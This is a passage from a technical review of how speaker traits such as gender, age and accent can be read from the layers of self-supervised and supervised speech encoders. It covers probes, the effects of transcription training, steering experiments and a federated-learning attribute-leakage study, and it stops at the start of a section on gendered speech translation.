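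Because the chance levels differ, the scores are easier to compare as (F − c)/(1 − c), the share of the distance from chance to a perfect score that each probe covers, where F is the macro-F1 and c is chance. For Whisper, this share is 88 per cent for gender, 62 for accent and 25 for age. For wav2vec 2.0, it is 85, 44 and 19. The order is the same in all three encoders, but it also depends on how the classes were defined. For example, telling teenagers from people in their fifties would be easier than sorting speakers into five adjacent decades.

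Each score is the best of 25 layers from a single training run, so it is biased slightly upward. Sampling error is about one point either way for gender and two to three points for age and accent, or more if many test clips come from the same people. Whisper and HuBERT are therefore level on gender. Whisper's 15-point lead over wav2vec 2.0 on accent is much too large to be due to chance. Whisper's far more varied training speech is a likely reason, but the two encoders differ in too many other ways to be sure.

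### Gender, and why its "best layer" means little

A macro-F1 of 0.94 may be close to the highest score achievable on Common Voice. In *Demographic Attributes Prediction from Speech Using WavLM Embeddings*, Yang, Thebaud and Dehak (2025) trained small networks on the averaged final layer of a frozen WavLM Base-Plus. Gender accuracy was 99.8 per cent on VoxCeleb2, a large collection of celebrity recordings, and 98.8 per cent on TIMIT, a corpus of read American English, but only about 91 per cent on Common Voice. Yang and colleagues suggest that the accuracy is lower there because volunteers report their own gender. Noisy home recordings could also contribute.

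Gender probes reached 98.8 to 99.4 per cent validation accuracy in all 11 encoders that Chiu and colleagues tested. These figures are probably a little too high because the training and validation data share speakers. Accuracy stays high across all layers. The best layer is 3 or 4 in the six 12-layer models. In the larger models it is layer 4 for WavLM and UniSpeech-SAT, 6 for HuBERT Large, 7 for HuBERT XLarge and 19 for wav2vec 2.0 Large. WavLM Large and wav2vec 2.0 Large both score 99.4 per cent at their best layers.

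Much of this flatness is a ceiling effect. Suppose that, along the probe's direction, the male and female recordings form two bell curves of equal width whose averages are d standard deviations apart. The best boundary lies halfway between them and has an accuracy of

Φ(d/2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With d = 6 the probe is right 99.9 per cent of the time, and with d = 4 it is still right 97.7 per cent of the time. A layer could lose a third of the separation between the groups and cost the probe only about two points. For groups that start 1.5 standard deviations apart, the same proportional loss lowers accuracy from 77 to 69 per cent.

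Men's and women's voices are easy to tell apart because they usually differ in both pitch and resonances, and averaging over time preserves both cues. In *Speech-based Age and Gender Prediction with Transformers*, Burkhardt, Wagner and colleagues (2023) cut wav2vec 2.0 Large down to its lower layers and trained what remained to predict age and gender. A single Transformer layer was enough for gender, but age predictions were considerably worse with fewer than six layers.

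When a probe's accuracy is nearly the same across layers, small chance differences in sampling or training decide which layer scores highest. The best layer also depends on which classes the probe has to separate. For age in HuBERT, the five-class probe of Bourrel and colleagues did best at layer 8, but a probe that only separated teenagers from people in their forties did best at layer 13.

Speaker identity has the same problem. When Chiu and colleagues choose the layer by accuracy on their 23,603 validation recordings instead of the 200 test recordings, the peak moves from layer 9 to layer 3 for wav2vec 2.0 Base and from layer 5 to layer 19 for wav2vec 2.0 Large. The Base result then no longer appears to conflict with that of Gubian and colleagues, who found the peak at layers 2 to 4.

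Reporting a range of layers is more informative than reporting only the best one. *Neural Representations for Modeling Variation in Speech* (2020) does this for accent. It measures distances between recordings in each layer and compares them with human ratings of accent strength. Its plots mark the best layer and every layer whose correlation with the ratings is not significantly lower.

### Why age is harder

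The age groups themselves cause part of the difficulty. Speakers aged 29 and 31 belong to different classes, although their voices may be no easier to tell apart than those of two people in the same decade. An estimator with normally distributed errors averaging six years in size would place someone from a middle decade in the right group only about 47 per cent of the time. Over all five groups the figure would be about 57 per cent, because people in the youngest and oldest groups can be misplaced in only one direction. The scores in the table are well below that, so coarse groups explain only part of the poor performance.

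Estimators that predict age as a number avoid the groups altogether. Their usual score is the mean absolute error,

MAE = (1/n) Σ |yᵢ − ŷᵢ|

where yᵢ is a speaker's true age and ŷᵢ the predicted one. Besides Yang, Thebaud and Dehak, Marmor, Zulti and colleagues (2026), in *VoxKnesset*, tested frozen encoders. They averaged WavLM Large's final layer over ten-second segments and fitted a ridge regression, a linear model that penalises large weights. One of their corpora is VoxKnesset itself, 2,300 hours of speeches by 393 members of the Israeli parliament with officially recorded birth years. Burkhardt and colleagues trained the encoder's Transformer layers as well, so their figures don't measure what a frozen model contains.

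| Study | Encoder | Corpus | Mean absolute error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang, Thebaud and Dehak | WavLM Base-Plus, frozen | TIMIT | 4.94 |
| | | Speech Accent Archive | 5.21 |
| | | VoxCeleb2 | 5.45 |
| Marmor and colleagues | WavLM Large, frozen | TIMIT | 4.6 |
| | | VoxKnesset | 6.3 |
| | | AgeVoxCeleb | 7.3 |
| Burkhardt and colleagues | wav2vec 2.0 Large, trained for the task | Four corpora | 7.1 to 10.8 |

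*Estimation of speaker age and height from speech signal* (2022), which also uses wav2vec 2.0, reports root-mean-square age errors of 5.54 years for men and 6.49 for women on TIMIT. Burkhardt and colleagues quote these figures as mean absolute errors. This makes the older system look worse than it was, because root-mean-square error gives extra weight to large misses and is never smaller than mean absolute error.

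An error in years also means little unless you know how much the speakers' ages vary. *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (2026) reports an extreme case. Gemini, Google's multimodal model, estimated the ages of children between 5 and 10 with an average error of 1.5 years. Guessing seven for every child would have produced a smaller average error of 1.1 years.

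R² is the share of the variation in age that the predictions explain, so always predicting the average age scores zero. Marmor and colleagues report a smaller error on TIMIT than on AgeVoxCeleb (4.6 years versus 7.3), but also a lower R² (0.43 versus 0.57). TIMIT's speakers are mostly young adults, so even a constant guess is rarely far off.

Age estimators also get worse on recordings from unfamiliar sources. Burkhardt and colleagues trained one model only on the telephone-speech corpus aGender and tested it on three other corpora. Its error was about one year larger on Common Voice, and four to five years larger on TIMIT and VoxCeleb2, than that of a model trained on all four, and it generally underestimated age. Marmor and colleagues trained on three corpora at a time and tested on the fourth. The error rose only from 6.3 to 7.6 years on the parliamentary speeches, but on another corpus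 it reached 14.2 years with an R² of −2.52, far worse than predicting the average age for everyone.

These failures suggest that estimators partly learn how a corpus was recorded, which could happen with Common Voice. Bourrel and colleagues found that all three encoders made more transcription errors on its clips of teenagers than on those of people in their forties. The gap was 6.4 percentage points for Whisper and 14.9 for wav2vec 2.0, while the gaps between men and women were at most 3.5 points. They list recording quality, sentence content and speaking rate as possible contributors. An age probe could rely on any of these differences instead of the age of the voice.

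Marmor and colleagues applied the ridge regression trained on many speakers' ages to earlier and later parliamentary recordings of the same person. The predicted age difference levelled off at one or two years, however many years had passed between the recordings. The regression had learned to distinguish older people from younger ones, but not how one person's voice changes with age.

A second model received pairs of recordings of the same speaker and learned to predict the time between them directly. For recordings 14 years apart, it predicted about 8.5 years with WavLM Large and about 10 with a large multilingual wav2vec 2.0. The vectors therefore change in a consistent direction over time, but ageing may not be the cause. The parliament's recording conditions probably also changed over the 16 years, and Marmor and colleagues could not separate their effect from that of biological ageing.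 With ECAPA-TDNN vectors, the predictions hardly changed with the time gap. Speaker-recognition training favours vectors that stay the same despite either kind of change, so this result fits both explanations.

A speaker's mood can also affect age estimates. On a database of acted German emotions, the model of Burkhardt and colleagues was off by 8.35 years on average, but by only 5.94 years on the neutral recordings. Human listeners also find it hard to judge age. In earlier work on telephone speech cited by Burkhardt and colleagues, listeners reached an F1 of 0.61 on age groups, compared with 0.54 for the best automatic system.

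### Why accent lies deeper

In all three encoders that Bourrel and colleagues probed, accent is read best from a later layer than the other traits. Its best layer is four or five layers after the best layer for age. In HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 it is only one layer after the best layer for gender, and that difference means little because gender can be read about equally well across layers.

*Speaker Group Encoding in Self-supervised Speech Recognition Models* (Herron, Rossato and colleagues, 2026) compared gender with several other traits in wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM, using short commands to smart speakers. Gender was readable from the earliest layers. Scores for age, dialect and native-speaker status started low and rose until about layer 10 of 24, then stayed fairly level in most models that had not been trained to transcribe. Accent therefore needs more processing than gender, but the evidence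 that it needs more than age is weaker. Transcription training may explain some of the gap between age and accent in Bourrel and colleagues' results, since all three of their encoders had it.

Recognizing an accent requires processing because it depends on which sound the speaker intended. A listener who hears an open vowel can't tell whether it is unusual without knowing the word. An encoder likewise has to represent the intended sound, at least roughly, before it can represent an unusual pronunciation of it, and a 25-millisecond slice of audio rarely contains enough information to do that.

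Averaging over time makes accent harder to read as well. As a rough model, the averaged vector is

h = s + Σ fₚ(mₚ + dₚ)

where s depends on the voice, fₚ is the share of the recording taken up by speech sound p, mₚ is that sound's typical vector and dₚ is the shift that the accent gives it. The voice enters at full strength. A vowel that fills 3 per cent of the recording contributes only 3 per cent of its shift, and the shares fₚ change with every sentence, which adds noise unrelated to accent.

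If speakers say the same words, the shares stay constant and accents should be easier to compare. Consistent with this, Herron and colleagues got better results from the first second of each command than from the last second for every trait except gender, where the choice made little difference. They suggest that the wake phrase at the start of the commands provides a stable basis for comparison.

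*Rethinking Discrete Speech Representation Tokens for Accent Generation* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses an ABX test, which compares recordings of the same word by three people, two of whom share an accent. The representation passes if the two recordings with the same accent are closer to each other than to the third, so no probe is needed. Before the comparison, the vectors are reduced to a limited set of codes, which may lose some detail. In HuBERT Large, accent information was most prominent in the layers just before the middle, and it was distributed across the layers differently from information about speaker identity and speech sounds.

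To make the test sensitive, Zhong and colleagues selected the words that best separated British and Irish accents. "First" and "work" separate them well because Scottish and Irish speakers pronounce the "r" and most speakers in England don't. The vowels in these words also differ. The "t" in "Scottish" and "last" is pronounced differently across accents, and southern English speakers shorten unstressed vowels more in words such as "however" and "from".

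In *What Can an Accent Identifier Learn?*, Yang, Shekar and colleagues (2023) looked for such cues inside a network trained to identify accents. They fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 Base on English read by 28 people, four for each of seven accents: American, Indian, Mandarin, Vietnamese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. They kept one speaker of each accent for testing. At first the network relied on recognising the training speakers, so it did well on them and very poorly on new ones. They then disguised the voices in about three quarters of the training batches by shifting the pitch and resonances and altering the balance of frequencies, which leaves the pronunciation mostly intact.

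The fine-tuned network identified the accent correctly in 75.9 per cent of the test clips. A classifier using a weighted mixture of the frozen encoder's layers was right on 63.7 per cent. Guessing would give about 14 per cent, so the frozen encoder already contains useful accent cues.

Yang, Shekar and colleagues first looked for these cues by measuring how strongly each layer's vectors correlate with the standard speech sounds in a pronunciation dictionary. The fine-tuned network scored about the same as the original encoder in the first eight layers, the same or lower in layers 9 and 10, and clearly higher in layers 11 and 12. A layer that preserves how a Korean speaker actually pronounced a "p" will match the dictionary's "p" less closely, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean that the layer represents speech less well.

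Plots of individual sounds supported that reading. Recordings of the same sound separated by accent increasingly from layer 1 upwards, and most strongly at layer 9. By layer 12, the fine-tuned network separated accents most clearly on these sounds:

- stops such as "p" and "b"
- fricatives such as the "th" in "this" and the "sh" in "ship"
- affricates such as the "ch" in "chip" and the "j" in "jump"
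- diphthongs such as the vowels in "boy" and "my"

The original encoder separated accents somewhat at layer 12 too, but mainly on a few simple vowels, such as those in "father" and "cat".

For prosody, the researchers predicted each word's prominence (how much it stands out in pitch, loudness and length) and boundary score (how strongly it marks the edge of a phrase). Accent training improved both predictions, mainly in layers 11 and 12. Accent cues are therefore spread over several layers, which is why *AccentCL* (2026), an accent classifier, combines several Whisper layers.

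The layer-9 finding depends on t-SNE, a visual method that places similar vectors close together on a flat plot but gives no score. With only four speakers per accent, some apparent accent clusters could be clusters of individual voices. The accuracy figures have a similar weakness, because the 7,762 test clips come from just seven people. Results from Yang, Thebaud and Dehak show how misleading such figures can be. On 5,655 clips from five speakers of accented English, all three of their classifiers identified the native language with 60.00 per cent accuracy, which is what one would expect if they were always right for three speakers and always wrong for the other two.

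Herron and colleagues also found that their linear probes learned to identify individual training speakers and match them to their groups. To discourage this, they reduced each vector to five numbers before classifying it, and trained the reduction to make a second classifier fail to identify the speaker from those numbers. This may also remove some information about the trait, since a person's accent is part of what identifies them.

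### One recording or hundreds

More speech from the same person should help most with traits whose cues depend on the words spoken. Rahman, Larson and Tejedor-Garcia (2026), in *Voice Privacy from an Attribute-based Perspective*, tested this on VoxCeleb2 as part of research on anonymising speech. They trained small classifiers on vectors from ECAPA-TDNN, which is a dedicated speaker-recognition network rather than a self-supervised encoder. To combine a person's recordings, they averaged the classifier's probabilities for each class and chose the class with the highest average. The 72 speakers in their main analysis have about 340 recordings each.

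| Trait | Classes | Random baseline | One recording | All recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 2 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Age | 3 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Accent | 29 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.75 |

The figures are accuracies, and accent means nationality as listed on Wikipedia. Gender accuracy has no room to improve. For age and accent, combining the recordings removes about 30% of errors. If errors in different recordings were independent, averaging hundreds of recordings would remove almost all of them. Most of the remaining errors must therefore be consistent across a person's recordings. Someone may sound younger than they are, or have a nationality that doesn't match their accent.

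The age result is weaker than its gain over the baseline suggests. The baseline guesses at random in proportion to class size, and its accuracy of 0.71 on three classes implies that the largest class makes up about 82 or 83 per cent of the data. Always choosing that class would match the accuracy from all recordings and beat the accuracy from one. Rahman and colleagues also report F1 scores, which rise from 0.79 to 0.85. Always choosing the largest class would give an F1 score of about 0.75 at most, so the vectors do seem to contain some information about age. The accent result is stronger, because the largest accent class can't exceed about 62 per cent of the data. Both gains are uncertain by several points because there are so few speakers.

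### An attack that ranks the traits differently

*Personal Attribute Leakage in Federated Speech Models* (Al-Ali, Ghavamipour and colleagues, 2025) found almost the reverse order. In federated learning, each user's device trains a copy of a shared model on the user's own speech and sends back the changed weights instead of the recordings. Al-Ali and colleagues tried to infer a speaker's traits from those weights after the model had trained on a single utterance. Each task had two classes, so guessing would be right half the time.

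| Task | wav2vec 2.0 Base | HuBERT Large | Whisper-small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male or female | 64% | 63% | 46% |
| Aged 18–24 or 35–44 | 100% | 97% | 94% |
| Native or non-native accent | 100% | 80% | 93% |

This doesn't contradict the probes, because the attack measures how training changes the model. One step of training changes the weights W by

ΔW = −η∇L

where η is the step size and ∇L, the gradient of the loss, describes how the model's transcription error on that utterance depends on each weight. If the model already transcribes men and women equally well, their recordings may cause similar changes, however easily a probe can tell the voices apart. A non-native accent that the model rarely encountered in training tends to cause larger and more distinctive changes.

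Al-Ali and colleagues tested this explanation on ten accents. Before fine-tuning, the attack on wav2vec 2.0 identified at least 90 per cent of the test speakers for each accent. After they fine-tuned the shared model on 137 recordings of those accents, the attack identified no more than 20 per cent of the speakers for any accent. The attack worked well in a separate test on five accents that the model had not encountered, such as Japanese and Polish.

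They didn't run the same test for age, where the explanation is less convincing because wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT were trained on audiobooks read by adults, who probably include many people from both age groups. The age experiment also used only 70 speakers, all men. The low gender scores don't prove that the weight changes lack information about gender, because the attack reduces each block of weights to its mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum, which discards most of the pattern in the changes.

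## Does training a model to transcribe remove the speaker?

Transcription training removes only part of the speaker information in an encoder. It makes individual voices harder to tell apart, mainly in the upper layers. Gender can usually still be identified from some part of the encoder, and information about accent hardly weakens.

The correct transcript of a sentence is the same whoever reads it, so training a model to transcribe might be expected to cause a much larger loss of speaker information. *Enhancing Dialogue Annotation with Speaker Characteristics Leveraging a Frozen LLM* (Thebaud, Lu and colleagues, 2025) shows how little a transcript reveals about the speaker. When the language model LLaMA was given only Whisper's transcripts and asked for each speaker's gender, it was right 70.55 per cent of the time. Always answering "male" would have been right 73 per cent of the time. LLaMA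 had no training for this task, so a better classifier might find some clues in the wording.

### What the training objective penalises

A loss that doesn't reward speaker information doesn't necessarily penalise it. To turn wav2vec 2.0 into a speech recogniser, engineers add a linear layer that scores about 30 characters at each time step, and train on transcripts. In the Base model, the layer's input at each step is a vector of 768 numbers, but its weight matrix has only about 30 rows, so more than 730 directions in the vector space have no effect on the scores. Speaker information can stay in those directions without increasing the loss.

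Training a model to transcribe discourages voice differences that change the character scores. The encoder also normalises its vectors, so when training strengthens the information about words, everything else takes up a smaller share of each vector. Both effects should be strongest near the output. In *Layer-wise Analysis of a Self-supervised Speech Representation Model* (2021), Pasad, Chou and Livescu compared a wav2vec 2.0 model before and after transcription training and found that the highest layers had changed most.

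Speaker information in the lower layers may help the model interpret the sounds. *Enhancing and Adversarial* (2022) based a training method for recognisers on this idea. The method rewards the model for identifying the speaker in lower layers and penalises speaker information in higher ones, on the hypothesis that both improve transcription.

### Gender and accent in Whisper

Whisper is a good test because it was trained on transcripts from the start. In *Beyond Transcription*, Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on the time-averaged vectors from each of the 32 encoder layers in Whisper-large-v3. They trained the gender probes on 2,000 clips from LibriSpeech, a corpus of audiobook readings, and tested them on 500 others. Accuracy rose from 55.5 per cent at layer 0 to 94.6 per cent at layer 25. Bourrel and colleagues found gender about as readable in Whisper-medium,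 using a different corpus and 50 times as many training clips.

For accent, Glazer and colleagues trained probes on speakers from New Zealand, the Welsh Valleys, South Africa and India, using 600 clips per accent, and tested them on 337 clips in total. The best probe, at layer 22, identified the accent correctly 97.0 per cent of the time, compared with about 25 per cent for guessing.

The accent figure of 97 per cent at layer 22 is hard to reconcile with the paper's layer-by-layer results, which omit that layer but list 79.0 per cent at layer 20 and 82.5 per cent at layer 25. The layer-by-layer percentages for single accents are all even numbers, which suggests they come from a different test set with 50 clips per accent. Accent is clearly readable in Whisper on either set of figures, but 80 per cent is the safer estimate. Even that would be too high if the same people appear in both the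 training and test clips.

A third probe separated LibriSpeech's "clean" recordings from its more difficult ones with 90.0 per cent accuracy at layer 27. Glazer and colleagues treat this as a test for background noise. But LibriSpeech's division is based on how many errors an earlier recogniser made on each reader, so the probe may also detect unusual voices and accents.

Glazer and colleagues also asked Qwen2-Audio, an audio language model that, by their description, uses the same encoder without changes, to identify the speaker's gender. Its written answers were right 87.8 per cent of the time, which is about 61 mistakes on 500 clips, against 27 for the probe. They conclude that the model contains more information than its answers show. However, the comparison favours the probe, which was trained on 2,000 labelled clips of the same kind of speech, while Qwen2-Audio answered without any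 such training.

None of these results shows how much speaker information transcription training removed, because there is no version of Whisper without that training to compare against. Wav2vec 2.0 exists in both versions, so it allows this comparison.

### One encoder with three kinds of training

*Beyond Decodability* compares three versions of wav2vec 2.0 Base: one with only its original self-supervised training, one trained further on transcription, and one trained further on speaker identification. The researchers used 100 hours of LibriSpeech and took up to 15 non-silent frames from each recording. Every speaker appears in both the training and test data.

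The first probes were ordinary linear ones on single frames. In the original model, speaker accuracy is 73.3 per cent at layer 3, about 50 per cent in layers 5 to 8, and 95.3 per cent at layer 12, the last. In the version trained to transcribe, accuracy falls towards the later layers but stays above the majority baseline throughout. This supports the suspicion that transcription training contributed to the very low accuracy that Mohamed and colleagues found in late layers with single frames.

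These accuracies don't measure how much of a layer's variance comes from differences between speakers. Suppose each of a layer's 768 numbers has a variance of 1 for reasons unrelated to the speaker, and one of them is also 3 higher for one group of speakers and 3 lower for the other. A probe can separate the two groups with 99.9 per cent accuracy, but the difference between them accounts for only 9/777, or 1.2 per cent, of the total variance.

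The main method in *Beyond Decodability*, the encoding probe, measures that share by working in the opposite direction from an ordinary probe. It is a ridge regression that predicts the vector from known features of the recording:

ĥₜ = Aaₜ + Pfₜ + bₛ + (terms for the word and its grammar)

Here aₜ holds 25 acoustic measurements, such as pitch and resonances, and fₜ holds the probability of each speech sound at time t. The term bₛ is a fixed vector for speaker s. The score is the share of the variance that the prediction fails to explain:

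U = Σ‖hₜ − ĥₜ‖² / Σ‖hₜ − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average vector. To find the contribution of speaker identity, the researchers remove bₛ, fit the regression again and see how much U rises. This puts all features on one scale. It also controls for overlap between them, since the rise reflects only what the other features can't supply.

At every layer, speaker identity contributes less than either the acoustic measurements or the speech sounds, both in the original model and in the one trained to transcribe. Transcription training reduces the contribution of speaker identity. In the upper layers, it also increases the contribution of speech sounds and reduces that of acoustic detail. Transcription training had the same effect in HuBERT and in larger versions of wav2vec 2.0.

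In the last four layers of the version trained to identify speakers, the full regression explains most of the variance, but almost none without the speaker term. Speech sounds barely contribute to the vectors there, yet a probe can still recognise them with better-than-chance accuracy. Similarly, speaker identity contributes little to the vectors in the top layers of the model trained to transcribe, but a probe can still detect it.

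The researchers also tested a wav2vec 2.0 model from the SUPERB benchmark's speaker identification task and were puzzled that it looked much like the original. The encoder likely never changed, because SUPERB freezes it and trains only the prediction head.

The ranking of features is less reliable than the comparison between models, because a feature described by more numbers can explain more variance. When the researchers compressed the 100 numbers that describe each word to 25, the words' contribution fell to about 57 per cent of its original size. Comparing the same speaker term across versions of one model largely avoids this problem.

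### Individual voices and broad groups

Two voices of the same gender differ less than a typical male and female voice do, so comparing them is a stricter test of what transcription training removes. In *Do speech foundation models perceive speaker similarity as humans do?*, Kishi, Yagi and colleagues (2026) used listeners' ratings of how similar two speakers sound. The ratings cover 100 Japanese speakers and 52 women recorded in English, and every pair shares a gender. For each layer of 43 models, Kishi and colleagues averaged each speaker's vectors over ten recordings, then checked whether speakers who sound alike also have similar vectors.

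In wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT models trained to transcribe, agreement with the listeners worsened towards the deeper layers compared with the original versions. Agreement stayed nearly constant in a WavLM model trained for speaker verification. The decline in the transcription models fits the verification results of Chen, Wu and colleagues, in which the encoder trained on transcripts did worse than the self-supervised ones.

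Kishi and colleagues found that supervised models, at their best layers, agreed with listeners slightly better than self-supervised ones did. This seems to suggest that transcription training doesn't remove the speaker. But the supervised group also includes speech synthesisers, whose task favours representing a voice accurately, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of that training.

Gender can remain readable even when a model loses much of its information about the voice, because men's and women's voices differ so much to begin with. Suppose training halves every difference between voices relative to the other variation in the vectors, and that variation follows a bell curve. A gender probe's accuracy would fall from 99.9 to 93.3 per cent, while the accuracy of a probe that tells two men apart would fall from 84 to 69 per cent, and picking one man out of hundreds would become harder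 still.

Herron and colleagues trained wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM models to transcribe part of Common Voice, then probed them on commands to smart speakers. Gender and age became considerably less readable in the later layers. Dialect and native-speaker status stayed about as readable as before, and native-speaker status sometimes became easier to read. Ethnicity also persisted, but some models barely encoded it in the first place. Training on speaker identification instead kept gender and age readable through the later layers but did not improve the scores for dialect, ethnicity or native-speaker status.

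Whether a trait affects pronunciation therefore seems to matter more than how broad the trait is. How readable a trait is also depends on the layer. Bourrel and colleagues found gender highly readable in HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 after transcription training, but their best layers were near the middle of the encoder. In Whisper-large-v3, the best layer is 25 of 32. It may come later in Whisper because a separate decoder generates the text, so the last encoder layers don't have to produce characters directly.

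A geometric measurement of Whisper also finds clear traces of the speaker at the encoder's output. Jo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Sound Go?*, compared two distances between recordings of acted conversations:

r = (average distance for the same words from different speakers) / (average distance for different words from the same speaker)

If r is 1, changing the speaker moves the vector as far as changing the words. The ratio was 0.848 for Whisper-tiny, 0.841 for Whisper-small, and 0.978 for DAC-VAE, an audio compressor trained to reconstruct sound accurately. The speaker therefore matters less, relative to the words, in Whisper's vectors than in DAC-VAE's, but still makes a large difference. These ratios are weak evidence about individual identity because the recordings come from a single session between one man and one woman, so every pair of different speakers also differs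 in gender.

### Whisper compared with WavLM

If transcription training discards information about the voice, speaker traits should be harder to predict from Whisper's output than from that of self-supervised encoders. Thebaud and colleagues compared Whisper with WavLM Large by connecting each frozen encoder to a frozen LLaMA, which generated the speaker's age, gender or emotion as text. They trained only the connector, a linear map from the average of the encoder's last layer to LLaMA's input space. In another version, a small Transformer first combined all of Whisper's layers.

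| Encoder output | Gender accuracy (%) | Age error (years) | Emotion accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper, last layer | 97.64 | 10.18 | 53.50 |
| Whisper, all layers | 98.53 | 5.95 | 50.02 |
| WavLM Large, last layer | 98.23 | 2.54 | 64.97 |

WavLM and Whisper are nearly tied on gender, but WavLM leads by 11 points on four-class emotion classification. When both encoders use only the last layer, WavLM's age error is a quarter of Whisper's. Using all layers cuts Whisper's age error by more than four years, so part of its deficit comes from reading only the last layer, where age may be harder to find than in the middle layers. Thebaud and colleagues attribute the deficit to a pooling step inside Whisper that favours transcription, but this is doubtful because the encoder only halves the frame rate at the start.

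WavLM's age result needs confirmation because its average error of 2.54 years is less than half the 5.45 years that Yang, Thebaud and Dehak reported for WavLM on celebrity recordings. The paper's transcription results also cast doubt on its accuracy, because its text gives word error rates above 90 per cent for every model, while its table lists last-layer rates of 28.94 per cent for Whisper and 27.62 per cent for WavLM.

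Thebaud and colleagues tested speaker verification only with vectors from ECAPA-TDNN, a dedicated speaker-recognition network, so the comparison of Whisper and WavLM doesn't cover speaker identity. The two encoders also differ in training data and design, not just in their objectives, so the results show which encoder is better for these traits but don't isolate the effect of transcription training.

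### How accent can help transcription

Accent differs from other speaker traits because it affects which word a sound represents. When a New Zealander says "pen", it can sound like "pin" to an American. A recogniser that takes accent into account can compute

P(word | sound) = Σ P(word | sound, accent) × P(accent | sound)

summing over the possible accents. Suppose a certain sound means "pen" 90 per cent of the time from New Zealanders and 10 per cent of the time from Americans, and half the speakers come from each country. A model that doesn't know the accent can be right only half the time. If it does know, it can be right 90 per cent of the time. The rest of the sentence usually makes the word clear, so the real benefit is smaller.

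An estimate of vocal tract length helps in a similar way, but mostly earlier, when the model is identifying vowels. Accent remains useful later, when the model turns sounds into words and spellings. In the wav2vec 2.0 model that Pasad, Chou and Livescu examined, transcription training consistently increased the information about words in layers 19 to 24, but not always the information about speech sounds. Herron and colleagues explain their results similarly, suggesting that speakers of different dialects use different sounds for the same letters and that non-native speakers may pause where native speakers would not.

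Some knowledge of accent may also help Whisper predict its training transcripts. These come from the internet, where a British speaker's words are more likely to appear with British spelling, so recognising the accent helps to predict "colour" rather than "color".

Accent could also remain detectable in a model's vectors even if it doesn't help the model transcribe. Recognisers make more mistakes on accents that are rare in their training data, and the vectors for speech that a model transcribes poorly may differ from the rest. A probe could then detect the accent from that difference.

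## Does a model use the traits that can be read from it?

Whether a model uses a trait that can be read from it depends on the model and the task. Some speech translation models rely on the speaker's voice to choose between masculine and feminine words. The evidence that speech recognition models use such traits is much weaker. Researchers shifted gender, age and accent inside three of these models enough that probes predicted a different group, but the transcripts hardly changed.

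Testing whether a model uses a trait involves three separate claims. The first is that a probe can read the trait from the model's vectors. The second is that intervening on those vectors changes the value that probes on later layers predict. The third is that this shift changes the model's output.

A very small model shows why none of these claims implies the next. Suppose its vector has two numbers, w and g. A positive w means that the word is "pat" and a negative w means "bat", while g is 1 for women and −1 for men. The next layer chooses the word from w alone. A probe can read gender perfectly from g, and adding 2 to g makes the probe classify every man as a woman, but the model's output stays the same.

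The shift can also fail to have a lasting effect on a readable trait. If the vector holds a second copy of g and the next layer overwrites the first copy with the second, changing the first copy alters a probe's prediction at this layer but has no effect on later layers.

Even a change in the output doesn't prove that the model uses the trait. Suppose the women in the training clips said "pat" more often than the men. The difference between the two groups' average vectors then includes some w as well as g. Adding that difference to a man's vector will sometimes turn "bat" into "pat", even though the model never uses g.

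### Steering three speech recognisers

Bourrel and colleagues tested all three claims in Whisper-medium, HuBERT Large and wav2vec 2.0 Large. They tried to make the vectors of a source group with many transcription errors resemble those of a target group with fewer. In Common Voice, for example, they steered teenagers' vectors towards those of people in their forties. In the Speech Accent Archive, where everyone reads the same English passage, they steered native Spanish speakers' vectors towards those of native English speakers.

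The simplest direction is the difference between the groups' average vectors in the training clips:

v = mean(target) − mean(source)

During transcription, they added this direction to the vector hₜ at every time step of one layer:

hₜ ← hₜ + α v/‖v‖

where α sets the strength of the shift. In other runs, they took the direction from a probe's weights instead. They steered only the clips from the source group, so the method requires knowing the speaker's group in advance.

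After a broad search over models, groups, layers and strengths, the researchers reran 22 settings and compared the transcripts with and without steering. Errors fell in 18 settings, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for the change was entirely below zero in only nine. Every reduction in word error rate was smaller than 0.7 percentage points. The largest closed about 8 per cent of the original gap between Spanish and English speakers, and it was measured on 36 clips.

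The table shows four of the reruns. The third column gives the share of source clips that a probe assigned to the target group before and after steering, at the first layer checked after the shift.

| Model | Shift | Clips read as target group (%) | Change in word error rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium | Male to female | 5.52 → 99.87 | −0.237 |
| HuBERT Large | Teens to forties | 17.87 → 98.48 | −0.440 |
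| HuBERT Large | Spanish to English | 2.78 → 47.22 | −0.684 |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | Male to female | 8.09 → 99.87 | +0.118 |

Steering wav2vec 2.0 makes the probe label nearly every man's clip female, but the error rate rises slightly, from 36.760 to 36.879 per cent. That increase could be due to chance, because its interval includes zero. The later layers also undo the shift almost completely. At the last layer, the probe labels 39.67 per cent of the clips female without steering and 40.56 per cent with it.

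The Whisper case is better evidence that a recogniser can ignore a shifted trait, because the shift persists to the encoder's last layer. There, the probe still classifies 96.53 per cent of men's clips as female, compared with 5.13 per cent without steering. The decoder receives these shifted vectors and makes almost the same number of errors as it does without steering.

Probe accuracy also didn't reliably predict which layers steering would work in. For gender in Whisper, the probe worked best at layer 9 and steering worked best at layer 23, and the two rankings of layers were essentially uncorrelated. For age in HuBERT, the rankings agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.64.

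The nine apparent successes are probably too optimistic. If steering did nothing, about one interval in 40 would fall entirely below zero by chance, and a search over many settings tends to select those chance results. Bourrel and colleagues had no untouched test set to confirm the results. They also didn't systematically try random directions of the same length, so the gains may have little to do with age, gender or accent.

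The small effects don't prove that recognisers ignore these traits, either. A recogniser that uses accent to interpret vowels should make *more* errors if steering makes it represent an Indian speaker's accent as English, because it would interpret the vowels by the wrong accent. Adding the same vector at every time step is also a crude way to change an accent, because an accent affects different sounds in different ways.

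### When the translation depends on the speaker's gender

The correct transcript of "I was born" is the same for every speaker, but a French translation must use "né" for a man and "née" for a woman. If the sentence gives no other clue, the voice is the only evidence of the speaker's gender. *Different Speech Translation Models Encode and Translate Speaker Gender Differently* (Fucci, Gaido and colleagues, 2025) examined how three models handle such words when translating English into Spanish, French and Italian. The correct forms are those that match the speakers' declared pronouns.

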